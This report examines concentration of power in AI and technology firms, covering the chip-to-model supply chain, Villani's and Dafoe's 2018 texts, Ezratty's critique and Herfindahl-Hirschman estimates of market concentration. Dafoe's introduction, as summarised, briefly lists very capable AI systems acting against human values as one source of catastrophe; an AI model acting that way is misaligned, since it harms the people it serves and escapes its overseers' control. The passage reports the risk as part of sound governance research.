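# The concentration of power in science and technology multinationals and the role of the state

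## The firms, the technology and the state's usual tools

The concentration of power in science and technology multinationals is a topic in AI governance, the study of how societies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. The central question is who should decide how a technology develops when a few private firms can build it and it affects everyone. Because a multinational owns or controls operations in several countries, another question is which states can influence it and how.

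Verdegem (2022), in *Dismantling AI capitalism*, treats AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries use, that keeps improving and that makes other inventions possible. The steam engine and electricity are the usual examples, and he points out that electricity set off a long debate about how much to leave to the market. Myers West's essay *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* focuses on the firms. She argues that a handful of them control the cloud infrastructure, data and labour that AI needs, and that for over a decade they have also influenced what researchers count as good work. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, which reviews three histories of technology, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025) suggests that the divide between public and private may matter more than the rivalry between East and West or the gap between North and South.

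Science and technology multinationals include drug makers such as Pfizer and Novartis, chip manufacturers and space companies, as well as AI developers. This report focuses on AI developers because the two founding texts do. Both date from 2018: a research agenda by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and a report to the French government by Cédric Villani, a mathematician who was then a member of parliament. The categories overlap. SpaceX, for example, launches rockets but also owns the AI developer xAI. According to Financial Times reporting relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, SpaceX listed on the stock market in June 2026 and planned to invest $88.1 billion that year, much of it outside its launch business.

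### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters, a trillion or more in the biggest models. During training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Leading models have processed tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in training runs of more than 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). These figures are incomplete for the newest systems because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing them for several of their largest models. After training, the developer still has to run the model every time someone uses it, which is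 called inference. "Compute" usually means the hardware and running time that training and inference use.

Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, divide AI production into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and frontier models are the strongest of these. The scheme leaves out skilled people and money, which every layer needs. The table below splits hardware into its main steps and lists the leading firms in late 2026.

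| Stage | Main firms, with the country or territory of their headquarters |
|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US); Huawei (China) |
| Chip-making machines | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea) |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) |
| Data centres and cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave (US); Alibaba, Tencent (China) |
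| Frontier and near-frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (US); Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot (China) |
| Distribution to users | Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI (US); Tencent, ByteDance (China) |

Training consists largely of multiplying huge grids of numbers, which ordinary processors do too slowly. Developers instead use graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many multiplications at once, or chips designed only for AI, such as Google's tensor processing units. Nvidia designs GPUs, but TSMC manufactures them, using machines from ASML to print the circuits onto silicon. TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory close by so that they don't sit idle waiting for data. Specialist companies such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States then package and test the chips. Stanford HAI describes TSMC as a single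 point of dependency for the whole chain, although its American expansion began operating in 2025.

The chips go into data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast network connections. By the end of 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of about 29.6 gigawatts, roughly what New York State draws at its peak. Cloud services rent out computing power over the internet, including to developers that lack data centres of their own. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over five years, starting in 2027, for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) observe in *Global giants in the AI supply chain* that OpenAI and Anthropic are at the frontier of model development but have little presence as sellers of compute or cloud services. The two companies are building capacity through partnerships and investment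 deals. Google and Amazon, by contrast, both rent out computing power and develop models.

Developers get much of their training text from the open web, but leading researchers have claimed that the supply of high-quality text there is nearly used up, and developers increasingly pay for more data. In May 2025, Amazon signed a licence with the New York Times to train on its articles. Mercor, a company that finds specialists to help train models, reached a valuation of $10 billion that October. Firms with popular online services also collect data from their users. Verdegem describes a loop in which more users produce more data, which improve the service and so attract more users. He was writing before ChatGPT, mainly about online platforms, so his account doesn't establish how strongly the loop works for today's chatbots.

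Skilled researchers are scarce too. According to figures that Chesterman cites, about 20% of people with new doctorates in AI went into industry two decades ago, and around 70% do now. Large firms also acquire staff by buying the companies that employ them, as Google did with the London laboratory DeepMind. Sometimes they hire a company's staff without buying the company. In July 2025 Google hired key employees of Windsurf, a start-up whose product writes software, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to some of its technology. Researchers can also leave established firms to start new ones. Mira Murati and other former OpenAI staff founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in its first large funding round.

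Few organisations can raise the capital all this takes. In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected their capital expenditure for the year to total $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, and the total includes some unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but most of the recent money has gone on chips and server sites. Even Google, Meta and Amazon each spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares (Business Standard, *AI capex boom*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund their spending and depend more heavily on outside investors. Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public share offering in the last week of October.

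The developer then has to make the finished model available to users. Developers offered access to 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the *AI Index* through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model that stays on machines under the developer's control. Some developers instead release "open weights", parameters that outsiders can download to run the model themselves, sometimes under restrictions. A firm that already has a large audience can offer its model to that audience directly. Google shows summaries from its Gemini model in search results, and Tencent has built its Hunyuan model into WeChat, the Chinese messaging service.

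Several firms appear in more than one row of the table. Frost and colleagues find that the large listed American AI firms each worked in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. They counted the layers by running the business descriptions in the firms' annual filings through a language model, so the result depends on how companies describe themselves. TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix have stayed specialists. Most companies in the industry are far smaller than any of these. Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *The geography of AI firms*, identify 1,246 firms that produce AI products or services across 32 economies. An industry with many firms can still have an oligopoly, a market in which a few sellers hold most of the sales, at one or more stages. High-bandwidth memory, for example, has three leading manufacturers.

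### State-led and privately led technology

In the middle of the twentieth century, governments led some of the largest technical projects. The United States government directed and paid for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and later the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon. Private companies did much of the work on both, but as contractors working towards a goal the government had chosen. One of the histories that Chesterman reviews, by Waqar Zaidi, covers campaigners who wanted to transfer aviation and atomic energy from national governments to international organisations.

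AI developed differently. The machine-learning methods behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but industry then took over the building of large models. The *AI Index* lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry, one from academia and the rest from collaborations and other bodies. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand for their performance, historical importance or citations, so the list is a sample of prominent systems that omits most small ones. Funding is also mostly private. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 alone, while Stanford HAI estimates that the US government's AI contracts and grants totalled $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024.

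The private figure counts financing such as venture capital, for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It therefore leaves out what Google or Microsoft spends on its own data centres, so comparing the two numbers understates the gap between private and public spending. The contrast is less clear in China, where the government runs "guidance funds", state investment funds that pursue both profit and policy goals. These funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI, so private totals alone understate Chinese spending.

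The American government is still involved in developing technology. In November 2025 an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, whose ambition drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project. Earlier that year, OpenAI, Oracle and the investors SoftBank and MGX announced Stargate at the White House. Stargate is a private venture that plans to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. American space exploration has also shifted towards private firms since Apollo, and these firms, above all SpaceX, now dominate it.

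### Home states, host states and their tools

A multinational's home state is the country where it has its headquarters. A host state is any other country where it operates or sells. The United States is Microsoft's home state, and India, where Microsoft pledged in December 2025 to invest $17.5 billion in AI infrastructure, is one of its host states. A country can be home to some firms and host to others, as the United States is to Nvidia and to TSMC's new American operations. But most countries are only hosts to the developers of frontier models. A home state can usually act on the parent company itself, while a host state's power is mostly limited to the firm's local subsidiaries and buildings and its access to customers there.

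States have a familiar set of tools for dealing with powerful firms:

- Law: a legislature or regulator sets duties and penalties, as California did in 2025 when it required large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols.
- Competition policy: an authority blocks a merger, forbids certain conduct or breaks up a company.
- Procurement: the government attaches conditions to what it buys.
- Funding: the state pays for research, training or public computing facilities, such as Europe's shared supercomputers.
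- Tax: the state takes a share of profits, or gives tax relief for activities it wants to encourage.
- Ownership: the state holds shares in a company, or provides the service itself.
- Emergency powers: in a war or other crisis, the government orders a firm to produce something or takes control of its facilities.

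## What Dafoe and Villani argued in 2018

### Villani's case for the state

In September 2017 the French prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani for an AI strategy for France and Europe. The following March, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2018) proposed measures ranging from data law and public purchasing to job training and the energy use of computers.

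Their case for a stronger state starts with data. A machine-learning system learns from examples, so whoever holds many good examples has an advantage. In their view a few very large firms held most of them, and they name Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft in the United States and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi in China. As evidence they cite a study in which the big American platforms received almost 80% of one month's visits to the 25 most popular websites in France. Web traffic is a rough measure of useful data, though, and they concede that a small dataset can give good results with the right model.

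Villani and colleagues also argue that countries that lead in AI will capture much of the value it creates elsewhere and control the systems that other countries use. France's education ministry had already signed an agreement with Microsoft, and its domestic intelligence agency used software from Palantir, an American company with links to the CIA. These purchases don't establish that either company, or the American government, could make a French ministry act against its will. Villani and colleagues' whole worry about independence depends on extrapolating from present purchases to future control, which may be reasonable.

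They argue that the market won't solve the problem, partly because French companies choose famous suppliers for convenience. A company that wants to use its years of records goes to one of the international leaders and hands over the data in exchange for advice, design and development. A smaller French supplier might do the job better or more cheaply, but the company has never heard of it. They also complain that Europe opens its markets to countries that protect their own, such as the US, whose Buy American Act favours domestic suppliers in government purchasing. They say Russia and China had kept most of their users' data at home, largely because of government policy. They conclude that market forces can't guarantee political independence and that "the role of the State must be reaffirmed".

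This conclusion also assumes that the state can supply what the market doesn't. Much of the evidence that Villani and colleagues report counts against this assumption. French administrations weren't organised to use AI, officials hoarded data in separate departments, and public buyers avoided new products because they feared personal liability. Villani and colleagues therefore propose reforming the state along with the industry, through a senior coordinator for AI and a shared centre of about thirty specialists to advise ministries. In 2018 it was far from certain that these reforms would make the state capable of this role.

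### What Villani recommended

To spread the benefits of data, Villani and colleagues want to treat some of it as a common good, a resource that a community uses and governs together. Companies in the same industry would pool data, with the state as a trusted third party between them. Driverless cars are their best example, because no manufacturer can record every road, driving style and kind of weather alone, and sharing test scenarios could make everybody's cars safer. If encouragement failed, the government could require companies to open particular data of public interest, such as the traffic speeds that transport services record. Villani and colleagues do not propose a general duty to open private data, partly because the largest internet firms might gain the most from it. Citizens could also retrieve their own data from online services, a right that European law was about to give them,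 and donate it to medical research or city planning.

Public support for industry would concentrate on health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. All four sectors serve a public purpose and, in the authors' judgement, needed a push from the state. They left out banking and insurance because private firms there were already moving and didn't want government help. Each chosen sector would get a shared platform where researchers, companies and public bodies could find data, software and computing power, though users would have different levels of access. The authors took this idea from the technology giants, which had grown by letting other companies build on their services. They warned that if public bodies didn't organise such platforms, a dominant private firm would do so and keep most of the value. Companies could also try out products in "sandboxes", where regulators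 would temporarily lift some of the rules.

For public research they recommend a supercomputer designed for AI, which researchers and companies working with them on joint projects would use free of charge. Since most projects need a few dozen GPUs and only a few need thousands at once, researchers would also get a package of time on a European cloud service. Suppliers for this service were scarce, and the experts they consulted thought that OVH was the only European company that could compete internationally.

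Public procurement is the largest sum of money in the programme. Villani and colleagues put it at €71.5 billion a year for the French state, public institutions and local government, and mention other estimates of €200 billion, depending on what is counted. They want more of it to go to new European products. Officials who had successfully tested a prototype often had to reopen the competition before buying the finished version, so Villani and colleagues recommend a type of contract that covers both stages. They also want to protect officials from blame when a risky purchase fails. At the European level, they propose letting governments favour a European supplier where competition is clearly unbalanced, which the rules at the time forbade in most cases.

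Public laboratories were losing researchers to private companies every week. Villani accepts that the state can't match the pay at Google or Facebook, but he calls for at least doubling starting salaries for public researchers. He also proposes a group of certified public experts to audit algorithms and databases. A court case, an investigation by an independent regulator or a request from the Defender of Rights, France's ombudsman, could trigger an audit. These audits would give the public some oversight of suppliers, both French and foreign. Most of the other measures help Europeans build alternatives but do little about the conduct of firms that already dominate.

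Villani and colleagues want to reaffirm the role of the state, but their programme is fairly moderate. They don't think France needs to create a "European Google", and they want the government to give innovators resources without steering them. None of their main recommendations involves breaking up or nationalising a large firm.

### Ezratty's objections to the industrial policy

President Emmanuel Macron responded to the report by announcing €1.5 billion for AI up to 2022. The technology writer Olivier Ezratty published a long critique, *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*, on his blog Opinions Libres on 30 March 2018. He praised the introduction and the attention to ethics, but complained that the report contained hardly any substantial industrial policy.

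Ezratty's main objection is that the French market is too small and the European market too fragmented. He thinks it almost impossible to create a world leader in digital technology without a large, uniform home market like that of the United States or China, but by his count 113 of the 135 proposals deal with the use and sale of AI inside France. He argues that helping start-ups sell in the United States would do more for them than a French quality label. Villani and colleagues do describe Europe as a market of almost 500 million consumers and suggest starting with Franco-German cooperation. But they largely concede that it is fragmented, admitting that national laws on health, defence and energy differ so much that France should first consolidate its own industry in those fields.

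This disagreement is partly about aims. Ezratty judges the programme by whether it would produce world-leading companies, whereas Villani and colleagues also want public services that don't depend on foreign suppliers. A French system for detecting disease early could serve that purpose even if it never sold abroad. Ezratty's argument still has some force, because a supplier confined to one country has fewer customers to spread its costs over, and its product may end up worse or more expensive than the American one. Antoine Petit, the head of the research organisation CNRS, warned against specialising in ethics while the Chinese and Americans specialise in business. Ezratty quotes this warning and fears that France will end up with neither specialism.

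Ezratty is also sceptical about data. He argues that a dataset is not enough to make a product, and that the more widely a government opens it, the less advantage any one company gets from it. He notes that French medical-imaging start-ups were already training their systems on American databases. Villani and colleagues could reply that they never proposed simply publishing everything. Their sector platforms would control access, supply computing power and help with labelling, because they hold that structured and annotated data is worth ten times as much as raw data. They also want sharing for reasons other than competitive advantage, such as road safety and public research. This answers the charge that they thought data was sufficient, but leaves open whether pooled data would help a French company catch up with Google, which Ezratty doubted.

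Villani and colleagues treat government contracts as a help to young companies, but Ezratty considers them the most dangerous trap of all. He says that selling to a large French company is hard and selling to the state is harder. The two sides agree on more than he suggests. Villani and colleagues describe the same delays, legal fears and wasted trials at length, and they propose contracts and protections for officials to address them. They also warn that the new procedures are very costly and need strong commitment from the administration. A start-up that relied on state orders before the reforms took effect would still face the problems Ezratty describes.

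Ezratty's attack on the supercomputer mixes two proposals. In their chapter on industry, Villani and colleagues suggest a prize competition that might produce a supercomputer built only from European technology. In their chapter on research, they propose a machine for scientists, with no such condition. Ezratty objects that the computer would probably contain American chips from Intel or Nvidia and would be out of date on the day it opened. The objection about chips doesn't apply to the prize competition, whose rules would exclude American ones, but it is much stronger against the research machine. Villani and colleagues do call for constant upgrades, which partly answers his concern about age. But a public computer full of Nvidia processors would free French scientists from American cloud companies and leave them dependent on an American chip designer. Villani and colleagues acknowledge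 elsewhere that Europe was neither sovereign nor autonomous in advanced processors and memory.

Ezratty blames some of these weaknesses on the way the mission worked. It heard 420 people, often in groups of 5 to 20, with five to ten minutes each, and he thinks each profession just argued for its own interests. Researchers did best, he says, because there were researchers on the team. The report was about dependence on foreign firms, yet its launch, he observes, came with announcements of new French laboratories for foreign companies, including Google's DeepMind and Samsung. He thought these good for French science on balance, although they would push up salaries and let the "wolves" in among the country's talent.

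### Dafoe's questions about firms and states

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), published that August, set out research problems for a new academic field. Dafoe worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote for people who prioritize extreme risks. His preface warns that the document is neither comprehensive nor authoritative. He discusses corporate power in short passages across different chapters, and many of these passages end in questions.

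Dafoe makes the economic argument in his chapter on international political economy. He writes that success in AI seems to bring large returns to scale, meaning that a firm's position improves as it grows, for two reasons. First, a service costs a great deal to develop but little to supply to each further customer, so the average cost per customer falls as customers are added, and the firm with the most customers can charge the least. Second, there is the loop between users and data that Verdegem also describes. Dafoe adds agglomeration, the advantage that firms and workers get from being close to others in the same trade, as in Silicon Valley. If these trends persist, a few firms could capture most of the value from AI services worldwide.

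Dafoe presents this oligopoly as a possibility, and his evidence comes mostly from consumer platforms. Google was effectively the only search engine, Facebook the only social network and Amazon the only online marketplace. He suggests that such "superstar firms" may help to explain why workers' share of national income was falling. Because capital is distributed less equally than the ability to work, a shift from wages to profits raises inequality. But his agenda also mentions that China excluded Google and Facebook. A determined government could therefore stop a global monopoly at its border, and the tendency towards a single winner was weaker than his list of companies suggests.

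Dafoe expects other countries to react. Those without an AI industry already feared missing the most profitable part of the world economy, and they might subsidise national champions or try to tax the leaders. Governments might also undercut one another's taxes to attract AI companies. He asks, without answering, whether they could agree on a global tax system to prevent this, or whether the companies are too tied to particular places for such a contest to start.

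Dafoe also discusses safety in his introduction, where he lists four sources of catastrophe: durable totalitarian government, war between great powers, very capable AI systems that act against human values, and competition so intense that everyone gives up what they care about to keep up. He calls these negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. A company that releases a dangerous system takes the profit, while people in other countries, or not yet born, bear much of the risk. He thinks good institutions, including norms and political arrangements, are plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with such risks.

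A firm left alone has an obvious reason to spend too little on preventing harm to others, but the agenda gives little support for the much bolder claim that institutions would be nearly sufficient. Elsewhere Dafoe treats the difficulty of making advanced AI safe as unknown, with views ranging from 1–10% of a system's development cost to well over 100%. If safety is that hard to achieve, institutions could succeed only by delaying or forbidding the system. The remedy for an externality could also be a tax, a liability rule or an agreement between countries rather than state control, and the governments that would have to adopt any of these may be causing some of the harm themselves.

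Dafoe asks at what point the state "would and should" be involved, but he answers neither the predictive nor the moral part of the question. The passage is about securitisation, in which a government treats a technology as a matter of national security. AI research was mostly open in 2018, but Dafoe thought this could change if governments came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous or militarily decisive. He asks what legal powers a state could use to close or control AI companies, how likely it was to use them, and how the companies and their researchers would respond.

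Dafoe is cautious partly because cheap surveillance, lie detection, automated persuasion and autonomous weapons could shift power within countries radically towards governments. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officers willing to carry out their orders, and autonomous weapons could remove that check. He also considers better outcomes, in which encryption lets the police search data for evidence of crime without reading everything, and software helps voters to coordinate, for example by promising to support a third-party candidate if 40% of the electorate does the same.

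Competition also worries Dafoe. If being slightly ahead brings great wealth or military power, developers have a reason to skimp on safety. He asks whether this gets worse as the race gets closer, a question researchers had begun to study with formal models. If it does, he says, the leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading to others. Such a policy would protect the concentration of power that his economic chapter describes. Dafoe therefore doesn't hold that more competitors are always better.

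Dafoe endorses only one proposal outright, an international agency that sets safety standards, which he calls "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible". He also describes bodies with progressively greater powers: one that checks compliance and authorises sanctions, one that can enforce the rules itself, and one that holds a monopoly on the dangerous technology. He accepts that safety may require centralised control over AI development, or close surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. But he immediately asks what the least intrusive arrangement would be and lists the usual defences against tyranny, including free elections, independent courts and the division of power, so it would be a misreading to cite him as an advocate of state control.

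### Where they disagree

Villani and colleagues worry about foreign companies and the countries behind them, while Dafoe worries about anyone who gets far enough ahead, governments included. Villani and colleagues object to French intelligence's use of Palantir because it puts an American supplier inside a sensitive public service. Dafoe's concern would also apply to what the agency could now do to French citizens, even if it bought the software from a French company. Villani and colleagues do discuss human responsibility for AI in policing, the courts and weapons, but they treat it as a matter of ethics, separate from their argument about power.

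The two texts also set out to protect different things. In the French text, Villani and colleagues give priority to political independence, public services and protection from discrimination. They set aside threats to humanity's existence as speculative and prefer to discuss algorithms already in daily use. Dafoe makes those threats one of his main subjects, and explains that choice by the priorities of the readers he was addressing. The two emphases are compatible, since an unfair system for allocating hospital care can do harm now, whatever one thinks about superhuman AI in twenty years.

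Their remedies could conflict, however. A preference for European suppliers is part of what Dafoe calls AI nationalism, in which countries spend heavily to build up their own industry. If enough countries did this, they might start the careless race he fears. The French programme of 2018 seems unlikely to start one, since it concentrated on uses such as medicine and transport and on computers for public research. The danger would be greater if a government applied the same reasoning to frontier models or weapons.

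### What needs testing

Dafoe and Villani both assume that a few firms will stay dominant, and both treat data as an important reason. The capital spending that Fitzgerald reported for 2026 makes it a serious possibility that the firms' advantage comes from owning chips and data centres, in which case data-sharing policies would do little to reduce it. Dafoe's assumption that each extra customer costs little also needs checking against frontier models, which use compute for every answer.

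Assessing the French fear of dependence requires cases in which a supplier or its home state changed terms or withdrew a service, and evidence of how quickly the customer could switch. It also requires knowing whether public spending reduces dependence or, as Ezratty suspected of the supercomputer, moves it to another supplier.

Villani and colleagues largely assume that the state means well and hope to make it more competent, while Dafoe leaves both its intentions and its competence open. Any proposal to give governments more power over AI firms needs evidence that officials can use it well and that courts, parliaments or voters can stop them when they don't. Helping new competitors might weaken the dominant firms but also make all firms less careful. Whether firms would become less careful depends on how strongly competition affects spending on safety, which neither text measures.

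## How concentrated the AI industry is, and whether that will last

Dafoe and Villani assumed that a few firms would stay dominant in AI. Testing this requires measuring economic concentration, the extent to which a few sellers, buyers or owners account for most of a market. Concentration is easily confused with size, market power or natural monopoly.

A very large firm can have a modest share of a very large market, and a tiny firm, such as the only bakery in a village, can have all of its market. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but had only 16% of the market for cloud infrastructure, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

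Market power is the ability to set prices or terms without losing customers to competitors. It often accompanies concentration, but two firms with nearly identical products may keep undercutting each other's prices. A firm can also win a large market share because its product is better or cheaper.

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could, such as piped water. The term describes a market's costs, which help predict how concentrated it will become, whereas concentration describes the market as it is now.

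### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so the biggest firm in this example has 40% of sales but contributes more than half of the index. A market with a single seller scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case about 3.3.

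If the two smallest firms merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30%, and the index rises to 3,400. The increase of 400 is twice the product of the merging firms' shares (2 × 20 × 10), because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab. *Guideline 1* of the US Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines treats a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated and an increase of more than 100 as significant. When a merger exceeds both figures, as this one easily does, the agencies presume that it harms competition, although the companies can try to rebut this. A separate presumption covers mergers that raise the index by more than 100 and create a firm with over 30% of the market. It doesn't apply here because the merged firm has exactly 30%.

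These thresholds are partly a matter of convention. The 2010 guidelines set them at 2,500 and 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A market of five equal firms scores 2,000, so it became "highly concentrated" under the lower thresholds of 2023 without any change in the market itself.

The index's usefulness also depends on how the market is defined. In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence*, which applies the index to the whole AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a broad or national figure may not correspond to any market in which customers choose between sellers.

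### Shares at each stage

The table below combines Akimitsu's figures with Synergy Research Group's newer cloud market shares (reported by Haranas) and Epoch AI's estimates of who owns AI chips. Most of Akimitsu's figures are based on market researchers' estimates for 2025. Index values marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published shares.

| Stage | What the shares measure | Largest shares | Index |
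|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | Supply, 2025 (Akimitsu) | ASML 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | Supply, 2025 (Akimitsu) | TSMC 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Supply, 2025 (Akimitsu) | Largest firm 57%, top three 100% | 4,174 |
| AI chips | Supply, 2025 (Akimitsu) | Largest firm 86% | At least 7,400* |
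| Cloud infrastructure | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 (Haranas) | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,360* |
| Ownership of AI compute | Computing power, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Google about 25%, top five 71% | At least 1,150* |
| Frontier models | Use through OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 (Akimitsu) | Largest firm 19% | 1,149 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steeply from the models back towards the physical inputs. Some of that rise comes from how he defines the markets. He treats extreme-ultraviolet machines as their own market, and since only ASML makes them, the concentration score has to be 10,000, while his model market includes every developer on a busy platform. He defends the narrow definitions by arguing that a chip manufacturer has few or no substitutes at these steps. This is convincing for ASML's machines, because a manufacturer that needs one can't buy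 it from anyone else.

The 86% for AI chips comes from analysts' estimates and presumably refers to Nvidia. Epoch AI gives Nvidia a smaller share, just over 60% of all the computing power in AI chips, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. One likely reason for the gap is that Google and Amazon install many of their chips in their own data centres instead of selling them. But a firm with a 60% share adds 3,600 to the index by itself, twice the American threshold, so the chip stage is highly concentrated on either estimate.

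Cloud infrastructure is much less concentrated, and its concentration fell slightly over the year. Amazon's share fell from 29% to 26% while Google's rose from 13% to 16%, and the five largest firms' contribution to the index dropped from 1,435 to 1,325. SpaceX, Anthropic and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, now have 2% or 3% each. These figures cover all rented computing. AI-specific services account for only about a third of the market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

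Ownership of AI compute is a better guide to who controls the hardware, and it has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates chip sales mainly from the sellers' revenue, divides them among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' reports, and converts every chip into its equivalent in Nvidia H100 processors. The results are medians from a simulation, have wide margins of uncertainty and exclude smuggled chips. "Ownership" is also used loosely, since outside investors own part of some data centres.

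Five American companies have 71% of the world's AI compute. Google is the largest owner, with about 25%. It has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together have just over 5% of the world total. With these shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of ownership by firm would probably fall between 1,150 and 1,800, so ownership may not count as highly concentrated by the US antitrust standard. But a foreign government worried about dependence on the United States would care more that all five companies are American than about the index.

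The figure for frontier models is the least reliable in the table. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one connection. Customers who choose a tool that makes switching easy are probably less loyal than people who pay for ChatGPT every month. Akimitsu labels the figure a proxy. He also cites an index of about 490 based on which organisations released frontier models in 2025, but that index counts a model nobody uses the same as a widely used one.

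Frontier AI development is much more concentrated by country than by developer. Akimitsu's concentration index for developers' home countries rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in his sample for 2025 and American ones 68, so competition is largely among firms from these two countries.

Distribution is harder to measure because companies report user numbers rather than market shares. Google's Gemini app reached 1 billion users in the third quarter of 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026), and OpenAI's products also have around a billion. Many people use both, and someone who asks one question a month may count the same as someone who uses the app all day. Still, the size of these two audiences suggests more concentration among ordinary users than OpenRouter's figures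 do.

### Why AI tends towards concentration

Dafoe's argument about returns to scale rests on fixed costs, which a firm pays once however many customers it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $5 billion to develop and $50 a year to run for each user. If n is the number of users, the average cost in the first year is:

average cost = $5 billion / n + $50

The average cost per user is $550 with 10 million users, $100 with 100 million, and $60 with 500 million. Running costs make the largest firm's advantage smaller than Dafoe's account suggests. The average cost for the firm with 500 million users is three fifths of that for the firm with 100 million, but it would be only one fifth if running the model cost nothing.

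Running costs are substantial. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute for inference and the rest for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Inference takes more compute as people use the models more, unless the models become more efficient.

Strictly speaking, the invented market is a natural monopoly, since one firm can serve 500 million people for $60 each, while two firms splitting them evenly would need $70. Customers might pay the extra $10 to have a choice. If development cost $50 billion instead, one firm would need $150 per customer and two would need $250, so the case for a single supplier would be much stronger. Whether frontier AI can support several firms therefore depends on whether development costs grow faster than the market. Those costs have grown fast. OpenAI's computing power increased about seventeenfold between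 the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra study these pressures in *Concentrating intelligence* (2025). According to Akimitsu's summary, economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent give the market for foundation models a structural tendency towards concentration. Economies of scope are savings from making several products together. The same model can write software, translate contracts and answer customers' questions, so a firm that sells all three services can spread the cost of developing it across them, while a translation specialist has to recover its costs from translation alone.

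Concentration in AI can reinforce itself. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a cumulative advantage in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. Firms with money can also reserve scarce computing capacity years in advance. The loop is weakest at the step from better models to lasting revenue. If competitors match a new model within months, its developer has little time to earn back the cost.

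Data could produce a similar loop. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this mathematically. In the model, the outcome depends on how strongly use improves a product, relative to how quickly the data lose their value. Several firms can coexist when this ratio is below a critical value, but above it the industry tips towards a natural monopoly. The paper argues that early AI stayed below the threshold because everyone trained on the same public text, and that training on users' ratings and model-generated text is pushing the industry over it.

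This result comes from a mathematical model, and the real industry may be nowhere near the threshold. A ranking from March 2026 also weakens the case for user data as the main cause of concentration. According to Stanford HAI, Anthropic, which has no search engine or social network, led the Arena leaderboard, which is based on people's votes between pairs of answers. OpenAI, with its huge audience, came behind Anthropic, xAI and Google. If user data were decisive, the companies with the largest audiences should have pulled away. The ranking isn't conclusive, though, since user data may matter more for search or shopping than for general reasoning.

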